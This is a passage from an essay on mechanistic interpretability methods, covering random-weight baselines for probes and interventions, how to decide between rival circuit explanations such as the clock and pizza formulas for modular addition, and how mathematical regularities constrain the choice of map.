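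The simplest test in this approach is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights. For probes, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues found that this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. It would help with interventions too, because in the Pythia results non-linear maps scored perfectly even on an untrained model, while linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained one. A high score for a linear map is therefore more informative than a perfect score for a non-linear map, which means very little.

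Researchers can't use a comparison with random weights to choose between two explanations that both do better on the trained network. The statistical approach makes that ambiguity visible, which would be better than publishing whichever explanation a researcher found first. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues accept that the result may be several useful models instead of one true algorithm.

### What would settle the choice

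Some rival explanations predict different results for an intervention that everyone accepts. The LessWrong model and the system it describes give different results for the input (1, 0), and the clock and pizza formulas predict different results for patching in the midpoint from another pair with the same sum. In these cases an experiment can decide between the rivals, if researchers fix the map before they see the result.

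The two versions of the bit circuit are harder to separate, because each can reproduce the other's interventions by changing more than one variable at once. Researchers first have to define what counts as changing a single variable, and their reason for that definition can't come from the intervention results. The network's construction can provide a reason, as it did when the bit network's units matched P1 and P2 but not D1. Further training could provide another. Suppose researchers train a network to compare new symbols in the second pair, but only on inputs where the first pair agrees. A network that computes P2 separately should also give the right answers when the first pair differs, while one that computes D2 from all four inputs at once might also need training on those cases.

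Mathematical regularities help mainly by limiting the choice of map in advance. In the network that adds modulo 113, the trigonometric formula specifies which cosines and sines to look for and what score each of the 113 possible answers should have after a patch. A researcher who takes the map from the formula has few numbers left to adjust, so a successful prediction is unlikely to result from overfitting. The non-linear maps that fitted untrained language models were not restricted in this way.

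A regularity can also show that two descriptions do not compete. The formula for the scores uses cos(x − y), which stays the same when x and y both increase by 30 degrees. Two researchers could therefore measure angles from different starting points on the circle and assign different values to the same activations. They would still predict the same scores after every patch, and the identity proves that no experiment on the scores could favour either starting point.
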